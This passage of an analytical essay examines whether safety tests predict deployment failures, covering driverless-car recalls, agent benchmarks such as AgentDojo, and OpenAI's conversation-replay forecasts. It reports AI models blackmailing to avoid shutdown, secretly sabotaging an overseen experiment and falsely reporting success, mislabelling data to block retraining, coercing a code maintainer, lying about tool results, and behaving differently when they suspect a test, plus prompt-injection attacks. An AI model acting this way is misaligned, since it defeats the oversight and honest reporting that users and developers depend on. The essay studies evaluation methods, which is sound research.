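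Both analyses cover limited conditions. The human benchmark in Waymo's data excludes freeways, and analysts object that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. Empty cars probably do not explain most of the difference, since crashes that inflate an airbag fell by the same 82%. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that an American insurers' association wants claims data on the severity, cause and repair cost of crashes before its members price driverless miles differently.

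### Harm after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, which caused much of the harm.

According to Cruise's recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, the car moved because its software misclassified the impact as a side collision and responded as it normally would, by pulling out of the traffic lane. Pulling over was meant as a safeguard, because a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Unlike the overseer's substitute moves in Pong, this maneuver was safe only if the software had classified the collision correctly.

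A collision count would be the same whether Cruise's car stayed still after hitting the woman or dragged her. The simulated driving test by Uesato and colleagues has the same limitation, because a run counts as a failure once the car touches a wall, whatever the car does next. A test could have exposed Cruise's fault only if it continued after the impact and scored the car's response.

More road testing would not have been a reliable substitute. Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver, and at those rates the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5 and 39%.

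### What recalls add to crash rates

A crash rate treats different faults alike, while a recall identifies a particular fault. For driverless cars, the remedy is usually a software update. These are some of the recalls since 2023:

| Recall | Cars | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Pulling over when the car should have stayed still after a collision |
| Waymo, February 2024 | 444 | Misjudging the path of a truck on tow, which two cars hit within minutes |
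| Waymo, June 2024 | 672 | Hitting a telephone pole |
| Waymo, May 2025 | 1,212 | Hitting chains, gates and similar barriers |
| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Passing stopped school buses |

The number of cars reflects the size of the fleet, not how often the fault caused harm. A collision-based test could in principle have caught the three faults in the middle of the table if the simulator had contained an oddly towed truck, a pole at the roadside and a chain across an entrance. The pole also shows how hard it is to set penalties, a problem the gridworld designers faced too. According to Waymo's recall report, its software had given the pole too low a score for the damage a collision would cause.

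The school-bus fault is different because it led to a recall without a collision. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, since children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a bus that was signaling this way. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times between August and November. Waymo's published injury-crash rate implies only about 11 such crashes in all its Austin driving up to March 2026.

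None of these passes injured a child, so they do not appear in the injury rate. Fremont and colleagues' distance rule would also miss most such passes, because a car can illegally pass a bus without coming within 2.5 metres of anyone. Waymo's crash comparison also leaves out crashes in which the company's car made no contact, even if the car may have contributed, because the police data used for the human benchmark exclude such vehicles too.

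The school-bus rule was a foreseeable addition to a list of forbidden behaviour, since learner drivers have to know it. A simulator could easily check that an approaching car stops and waits while the bus's stop sign is out. But passing that test would not necessarily predict how the car behaves on the road. The Austin district reported further illegal passes after Waymo updated its software in November 2025.

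## What safety benchmarks for language-model agents measure, and whether they agree

Most safety benchmarks for language-model agents rely on rules that a program could check, much as it could check whether a driver passed a stopped school bus. These agents are language models that can use tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets researchers compare models.

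### A task, a sandbox and a check

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a typical benchmark to test resistance to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Each test has four steps:

1. A user gives the agent a task, such as summarising the day's appointments.
2. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect anyone. The inbox, calendar and files are objects in a computer program, filled with invented data.
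3. The agent comes across the attacker's instructions, perhaps in an email telling it to send a security code to a stranger.
4. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and another checks whether it achieved the attacker's goal.

Combining 97 user tasks with various attacker goals gives 629 test cases.

The attacker's goal plays the same role as the forbidden zone in Pong. Researchers define it before the agent runs, and a program can detect whether it was achieved. An agent that ignores the attacker but emails the summary to the wrong person passes the security check, although it may fail the check on the user's task.

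*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* shows how common this design is. Of the 40 benchmarks it covers, 34 use sandboxes and 28 score runs by rule. Only five use more realistic settings. Four of these run real software in containers (isolated computing environments), and one uses live systems. Even five may be too many, because the survey counts AgentDojo among the four. Only two benchmarks weight failures by severity. In the rest, an unnecessary notification can count as much as a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account.

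A benchmark can use realistic software and still define failure unrealistically. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built with three frameworks that companies use, with simulated tool replies. It discarded scenarios with several equally valid solutions because these led to inconsistent scoring. Each remaining scenario has a single correct sequence of tool calls, which excludes much ordinary work. Over half of the stronger models' failures were omitted steps, such as not checking for conflicts before adding an event to a calendar, and few people would call these errors catastrophes.

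### Whether realistic settings reveal more unsafe behaviour

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a real command line, browser and file system, and local copies of workplace websites. Other language models played colleagues and customers, some with harmful aims. After each of the 356 tasks, a script checked for damage such as a deleted file. GPT-4.1 also read each run's record and judged whether the agent had done, or tried to do, anything unsafe. By its judgement, seven models behaved unsafely in 49 to 73% of the runs that reached a point of risk.

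The survey contrasts OpenAgentSafety with ToolEmu, an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 simulates the tools' replies. OpenAgentSafety found unsafe behaviour in 50 to 86% of risky tasks even when the user meant no harm, while the safest agent in ToolEmu failed 23.9% of the time. The survey concludes that more realistic settings reveal higher rates of unsafe behaviour. But the two benchmarks use different tasks, models and scoring methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of realism. It also compares only the safest agent's result on ToolEmu with a range of results on OpenAgentSafety.

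The OpenAgentSafety percentages also leave out runs in which the agent failed before any risk arose, for instance because it couldn't log in to a website. Between 35% and 49% of runs ended this way. The table also gives the share of all runs that GPT-4.1 judged unsafe, calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Failed before any risk (%) | Judged unsafe, of runs that reached a risk (%) | Judged unsafe, of all runs (%) | Damage found by script, of runs that reached a risk (%) |
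|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 49.1 | 30 | 49.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 | 31 | 32.9 |
| GPT-5 | 34.8 | 52.6 | 34 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3 | 62.2 | 33 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 32 | 32.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 | 65.8 | 36 | 32.6 |
| o3-mini | 43.3 | 72.7 | 41 | 32.3 |

Across all runs, these agents' rates of unsafe behavior fall to between 30 and 41%. The higher range may still be a better guide to future agents, which will get past the login page more often.

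The two scoring methods also rank the models very differently, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Five of the script's seven rates are within about half a percentage point of each other, so their order means little. However, the two models that caused the most damage by the script's count, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are among the three that GPT-4.1 rated safest. More capable agents may complete more of the harmful actions they begin, which would raise the script's count. In 15% of Claude Sonnet 4's tasks, GPT-4.1 also missed harm that the script had found and rated the run safe.

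Testing whether realism itself matters would require running the same agents on the same tasks in both settings. According to the survey, ToolEmu's developers ran a less demanding test, in which human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures flagged by the simulation to be real-world risks. This is evidence that the simulator finds plausible kinds of failure, but it doesn't show how often those failures happen in use or how many others the simulator misses.

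Simulated tools remain popular because they are quick and cheap. ToolEmu takes about 15 minutes for work that would take about eight hours in a real sandbox. *SchemeArena* (2026) also uses a language model to write tool replies, because real services can change or disappear. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that a prompt injection might fool the simulator as well as the agent. Singapore AISI (2026) reports that when two government AI safety institutes ran shared scenarios, some agents behaved as if they knew they were in a simulation, and some simulated users swapped roles with the agent.

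### Twelve models on four benchmarks

The survey also compared how four benchmarks rank twelve models:

- AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests.
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it falls for prompt injections.
- ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical, legal or safety rules to meet a performance target.

To compare the rankings, the survey uses Kendall's W. If m benchmarks each rank n models without ties, then

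W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is found by adding up each model's ranks, subtracting the average total from each total, squaring the differences and summing them. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. With four random rankings, it averages 0.25. The survey reports a W of 0.10 and a p-value of 0.94, so random rankings would show at least this much agreement 94% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks. The calculation covers the 11 models with complete results. On InjecAgent, ten of them fell for no attacks and the other, Grok 4.20, fell for one in 50, so the benchmark provides almost no information about how these models rank. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 failed between two and ten times in 50 tests, so chance could easily change their order. With this many models and benchmarks, W would have to reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant, so the test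 could easily miss moderate agreement.

The AgentDojo results have a more serious problem. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 1.00, which the survey reports as every attack succeeding. These scores are 1 minus "security". In the original AgentDojo code, however, the security function checks whether the attacker's goal was met. One minus its average is therefore the share of attacks that failed, and a score of 1.00 would mean that every attack failed.

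The definition alone doesn't settle the matter, because the survey seems to have used a later version of the benchmark. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes security as avoiding the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which is the opposite. Other results suggest that the survey's column is upside down:

- In that later version, attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 8.5% of the time and against GPT-4o 31.4% of the time. It would be surprising if they always succeeded against much newer models.
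- An attack counts as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's task, a definition that NIST, the US standards agency, also uses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 83.3% of ordinary user tasks with no attack present, so a perfect record on attackers' tasks is unlikely.
- The three models that supposedly fell for every injection in AgentDojo fell for none in InjecAgent.

Models rank similarly across AgentDojo's office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The survey argues from this that the scores are genuine, but the rankings would be just as similar if all the scores were reversed. The result for Llama 4 Maverick, the twelfth model, is evidence against a reversal, because 42% of the attacks in InjecAgent succeeded against it, while a reversal would mean that only 8% did in AgentDojo. A reversal still seems much more likely than not.

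The table shows how much this matters. Its values come from the survey's rounded scores, with a standard correction for ties, which may be why the first value is 0.19 rather than the published 0.10.

| Data included | Average W for random rankings | W as printed | W with AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, 11 models | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| Without InjecAgent | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
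| Without InjecAgent or Grok 4.20 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

With the column reversed, the agreement among all four benchmarks would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Much of it comes from Grok 4.20, which would rank as the least safe of the 11 models on every benchmark. Among the other ten models, agreement this strong would arise by chance about one time in six. The survey's strongest relationship between two benchmarks would also change sign, so models that resisted prompt injection would tend to break fewer rules on ODCV-Bench.

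### Why benchmarks can disagree and still predict

Even if the published W were correct, it would not show that the benchmarks fail to predict harm, because benchmarks that predict different harms can rank models differently. Suppose AgentHarm perfectly predicted which models help criminals, and ODCV-Bench perfectly predicted which ones falsify company records. If models that do one are no more likely to do the other, the two rankings would be unrelated. That would only be a reason not to combine the benchmarks into a single safety score.

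Agreement between benchmarks does not show that they predict anything. Two benchmarks might rank models in the same order because general competence raises scores on both, or because both contain the same mistake.

Disagreement between two measures is a bigger problem when they are supposed to capture the same thing. In OpenAgentSafety, the script and GPT-4.1 scored the same runs, so their conflicting rankings cast doubt on any claim about which model is safer. But we can't tell from the conflict which measure better reflects harm in deployment.

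In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's reliability as its ability to inform real decisions in a stated setting for a stated time. They examined 26 language-model benchmarks, listed 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users, and found significant risks in all 26. They scored each benchmark on the precautions described in its public documents, such as keeping the answers secret, using expert estimates of how much each precaution helps. A high score makes it more plausible that a benchmark predicts outcomes in deployment, but doesn't measure whether it does.

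### When one detail changes the result

Small changes to a scenario can greatly change an agent's behavior. The survey describes a 2026 study by Hopman and colleagues on scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues a goal against its users' wishes. Removing one tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, while more oversight sometimes raised it by up to 25%. Because the rate is so sensitive to the setup, neither figure is a sound forecast for deployment, where tools and instructions vary from user to user.

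The way researchers build scenarios makes the rates even harder to interpret. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces for what it calls unsanctioned behaviour. For example, a model that sorts messages for a chief executive might hide one that recommends shutting the model down. The first versions of the tests typically produced no such behaviour, so the researchers modified them until it appeared.

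Searching through many wordings of a scenario for one that makes a model fail can mislead even careful researchers. Suppose they try 50 wordings, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and run each 20 times. There is about a 55% chance that at least one wording will show a failure rate of 20% or more. If they choose that wording, remove the threat of shutdown and test again, the rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect. They might then wrongly conclude that the model had been protecting itself.

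To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their modifications on randomly chosen models and versions of each scenario. They then varied 12 features independently and collected more than 600,000 samples. Six features, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well. Some of the largest effects came from giving the model a goal, putting that goal in conflict with people's wishes, and telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of.

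The researchers argue for studying such changes instead of absolute rates. If a model rarely interferes with its own shutdown, it may care little about surviving, or it may just be reluctant to interfere with any established procedure. Those explanations lead to different predictions for a threat that doesn't look like a shutdown. Varying whether interference would succeed can help distinguish between them. Studying changes gives better evidence about which circumstances make a failure more likely, but it doesn't forecast the failure rate in deployment.

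### What a blackmail scenario says about deployment

In experiments that Anthropic reported in 2025, models acting as agents blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Critics of such research, including Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, objected that it was anecdotal and lacked clear hypotheses and proper controls. The blackmail might reflect a general tendency of models to protect themselves, or researchers might be able to provoke almost any behaviour with a carefully designed scenario.

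A year later, in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in newer models. They invented scenarios where a failure would do harm, had an AI auditor act them out with each model, and read the transcripts. They then ran the most revealing scenarios 20 times per model.

In one scenario, an agent has objected to an experiment at an AI company, but the project leader has decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of them, it replaced important data with zeros and reported that the training run had succeeded. The other 11 models did something similar only once in 220 runs, although many openly blocked or altered the experiment without permission. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general ranking because they developed the scenario mainly using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude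 Opus 4.5. Another model might sabotage a project that conflicted more with its values.

Two of their other experiments show how much a ranking can depend on the scenario. In the first, a company founder asks the agent to alter records that could reveal fraud. In the second, a model must label transcripts in which another model refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label is "non-compliant", but the model is told that this label will be used to train such refusals out of future models.

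| Model | Altered the records | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 20 of 20 runs | 12% of 90 attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 runs | 82% of 90 attempts |

The first experiment alone would suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far safer, but the second suggests the reverse. The second comparison isn't neutral either, because its transcripts came from an earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent and involved causes that Claude models often defend.

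The labelling experiment also matters for benchmarks that use language models as judges. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time under the original instructions, but 17% of the time when told that training would instead penalise the label "compliant". The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated consequences. A stricter definition of compliance reduced wrong labels under the original instructions to 7%, but in most of the other cases the model gave no valid label.

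A high failure rate in a contrived scenario is only one part of the failure rate in deployment:

rate in deployment = Σ (how often a situation arises × how often the model fails in it).

If a model commits blackmail 95% of the time in a situation that arises once in 10 million sessions, it will do so about once per 10 million sessions. If it also deletes the wrong file 0.1% of the time in a situation that arises once in 100 sessions, it will do that 100 times per 10 million sessions. Blackmail may still deserve more attention because it is more serious. But, as with driving failures found by search, nobody knows how often most contrived situations occur. Forecasts based on real conversations avoid part of this problem because they start with situations that users have created.

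Contrived scenarios are better at showing which kinds of failure are possible. Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. The agents in the 2025 experiments used blackmail to avoid a shutdown, but in both cases an agent tried to coerce someone who stood in its way. The incident suggests that the experiments were not simply a false alarm, though a single case can't confirm the rates they found.

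A low failure rate in a well-known scenario is weaker evidence about untried situations once developers have worked to fix the behaviour in that scenario. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but the 2026 search found different failures in newer models, including Anthropic's. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

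## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's models on users' past ChatGPT conversations rather than invented scenarios. OpenAI can see how its models behave after release, so the team could compare its forecasts with what happened.

### The five steps of a replay

The method, which they call deployment simulation, works like this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages.
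2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Have an automated auditor search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any that it finds, write a grading prompt for each kind, and have another model count the cases. Freeze the prompts and the resulting rates, which are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

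Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 for a train time. The replay discards GPT-5.2's answer, gives GPT-5.4 the conversation up to the user's question, and checks whether GPT-5.4 looks up the time or invents one.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were types of forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned.

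The forecasts for the earlier releases were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

### Replay against two simpler forecasts

One of the forecasts compared with replay came from OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This test covers only nine of the content categories. Across three releases, the real failure rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

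The gap between the two methods comes from two categories. Three of the 13 cases concerned support for extremism. The difficult prompts had produced no failures there in any of the models, so they predicted no change and counted as wrong each time. This weakness matters, since extremist replies became more than five times as common with GPT-5.4, but it is limited to one category. In the other ten cases, replay was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven. They disagreed in only two of these ten, both about help with violent crime, and replay was right both times.

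The second rival forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. It was much harder to beat. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | No-change forecast (GPT-5.2's real rate) | Replay forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
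| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would fall by half, and they rose.

The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. GPT-5.4's most common misbehaviour was about 150 times as common as its rarest, so any forecast that gets the rough sizes right will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

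The registered comparison used a score that measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right. For a forecast rate p and K cases in N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. Replay scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. If the two forecasts were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to replay about two times in three (p = 0.66).

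Common behaviours dominate this average. With fabricated facts excluded, replay would have beaten the no-change forecast, and with lying about tools excluded, it would have lost by much more. Replay also looked better for a short time because of a data error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look poor and gave a p-value of 0.20.

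OpenAI argues that the categories with large changes matter most for a release decision. Replay was more accurate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine that changed less. But selecting the categories that changed most guarantees that a no-change forecast will look inaccurate, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. A developer has only predicted changes at that point, which may be real or artefacts of the simulation.

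### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. It was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over these releases, and the automated audit of replayed conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1 came out. This is encouraging evidence that replay can reveal new kinds of failure, but it is only one example, the behaviour was fairly common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the audit.

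The same behaviour produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast was off by a factor of only 3.2.

To find the causes of such errors, the team ran another replay after the release, in which GPT-5.4 answered conversations taken from its own deployment. Write r(A→B) for the misbehaviour rate when model A answers conversations taken from model B. The forecast was r(5.4→5.2), so

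real rate / forecast = [real rate / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4→5.2)].

In the first bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference comes from the simulated environment, for example from tools that respond differently from the real ones. The second bracket measures the effect of changes in what users ask, because only the source of the conversations differs.

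The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed.

This is better than the reverse, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask a new model. Misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, so the latest conversations may give better forecasts than a sample spanning several months. OpenAI changed its models' standing instructions during these deployments, which may explain some of the variation.

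According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, the company now estimates the environment's error before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing the simulated rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The company also now predicts changes in these rates by comparing one simulation with another, so that errors common to both cancel out.

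The replay of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, contained no calculator hacking. That result calls for some caution given the earlier 21-fold underestimate, although the simulation had changed considerably since then. Because of those changes, OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with that model's real rates, so the GPT-5.5 release added little to the record of checked forecasts.

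### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder for a coding agent, which may run hundreds of commands that read or change files, databases and websites. An unreleased agent with access to the live systems could do the very damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' replies. They gave it four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that the same command could get the same reply
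- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands
- a database of past commands and replies
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything

In a test of realism, a GPT-5.4 judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

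A judge might still miss a difference that affects how often an agent misbehaves. Comparing a replay's misbehaviour rates with known rates is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 repeated tasks that OpenAI's staff had used it for, its misbehaviour rates were only just within the margin of error of the real ones.

The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol gives some evidence that replaying tasks can rank models by how often they take severe misaligned actions in real use. OpenAI defines these as actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol took them more often than GPT-5.5 in replayed tasks, and OpenAI found an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use.

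OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged severe actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But the simulation was less convincing than in the earlier study, with the judge picking the simulated run 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, so the real difference between the two models could be smaller. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

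### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. For any two models, predictions from WildChat correctly identified which would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

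In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended this test to five OpenAI models. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11. They also ranked the models in each of 18 categories. The average rank correlation with the real order was 0.57, so the old conversations contain some information about which model fails less.

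The predictions were worst for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the others. That figure can't be typical, because these are six of their eight categories of misaligned behaviour, and the average error across all eight was only 3.6. A few extreme cases may have inflated it. Some weakness in these categories is still to be expected, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and few resemble a long task with tools.

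Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which can show that the model had identified a statement as false. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, their average WildChat error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but this difference could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. A judge model looked for any behaviour it classified as misaligned. For the 11 models with results on both tests, the ranking almost matched (rank correlation 0.97) that of Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in high-stakes situations that it invents.

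One explanation is that the same general tendency governs both ordinary replies and behaviour when the stakes are high. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Newer models may also do better on both tests for unrelated reasons.

### Extrapolating from a small test to a large deployment

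A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures before one occurred.

A model's output is usually partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. An ordinary test takes one answer to each query and records a pass or a failure. If every query passes, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the average failure rate, but the test doesn't show which queries came close to failing. Elicitation probabilities show this, and the highest of them indicate how quickly the risk grows as the number of queries increases.

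Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C / nᵏ,

and fit the constants C and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln Q by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fraction is two-thirds:

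| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | 12.9% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would have seen none with more than about a 1% chance of causing harm, but should expect 100,000 queries to include one with about a 13% chance.

Harm can also become likely when no single query is very dangerous. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n queries is

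1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are their elicitation probabilities. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance, the total is about 63%.

To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For efficiency, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

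The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were tiny. A simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the top ten, was off by an average factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

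Forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling word, such as a key ingredient. They were off by an average factor of about 1.5. The researchers also gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, but a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it would do as an agent.

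In all these experiments, the "deployment" was a larger sample from the same source as the test. Jones and colleagues therefore showed that their method can often work when the deployment sample is up to 1,000 times larger than the test sample, but they did not show that the test queries resemble real ones. Real attackers, for example, change their requests when the first ones fail. Replay uses real conversations, but its sample is limited. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the bias, much as Uesato and colleagues did with racing tracks.

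### Failures that replay is likely to miss

Even a large audit can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that the audit would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit could therefore rule out new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in more than about one conversation in 35,000 (0.003%). Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. If one query in 35,000 led to a failure, a billion queries would include more than 28,000 failures.

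Old conversations can't show how people will use a model's new abilities. Changes in users' requests caused fairly small forecasting errors for GPT-5.4, but it was a similar product to GPT-5.2. If a new model could make purchases for the first time, few of the replayed conversations would include requests to buy something. The ChatGPT study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and other companies' products built on OpenAI's models.

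The method generates only one new reply per conversation, and the graders judge only that reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and found no meaningful improvement. But a chatbot might make someone dependent on it through hundreds of messages that each look harmless, and graders that judge one reply at a time could miss this both before and after release.

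Using the same graders before and after release can also hide their mistakes. If they miss half of all fabricated facts in both the replay and the real conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though both are half the true rate. A harm with no grader doesn't appear in the comparison unless the audit finds it.

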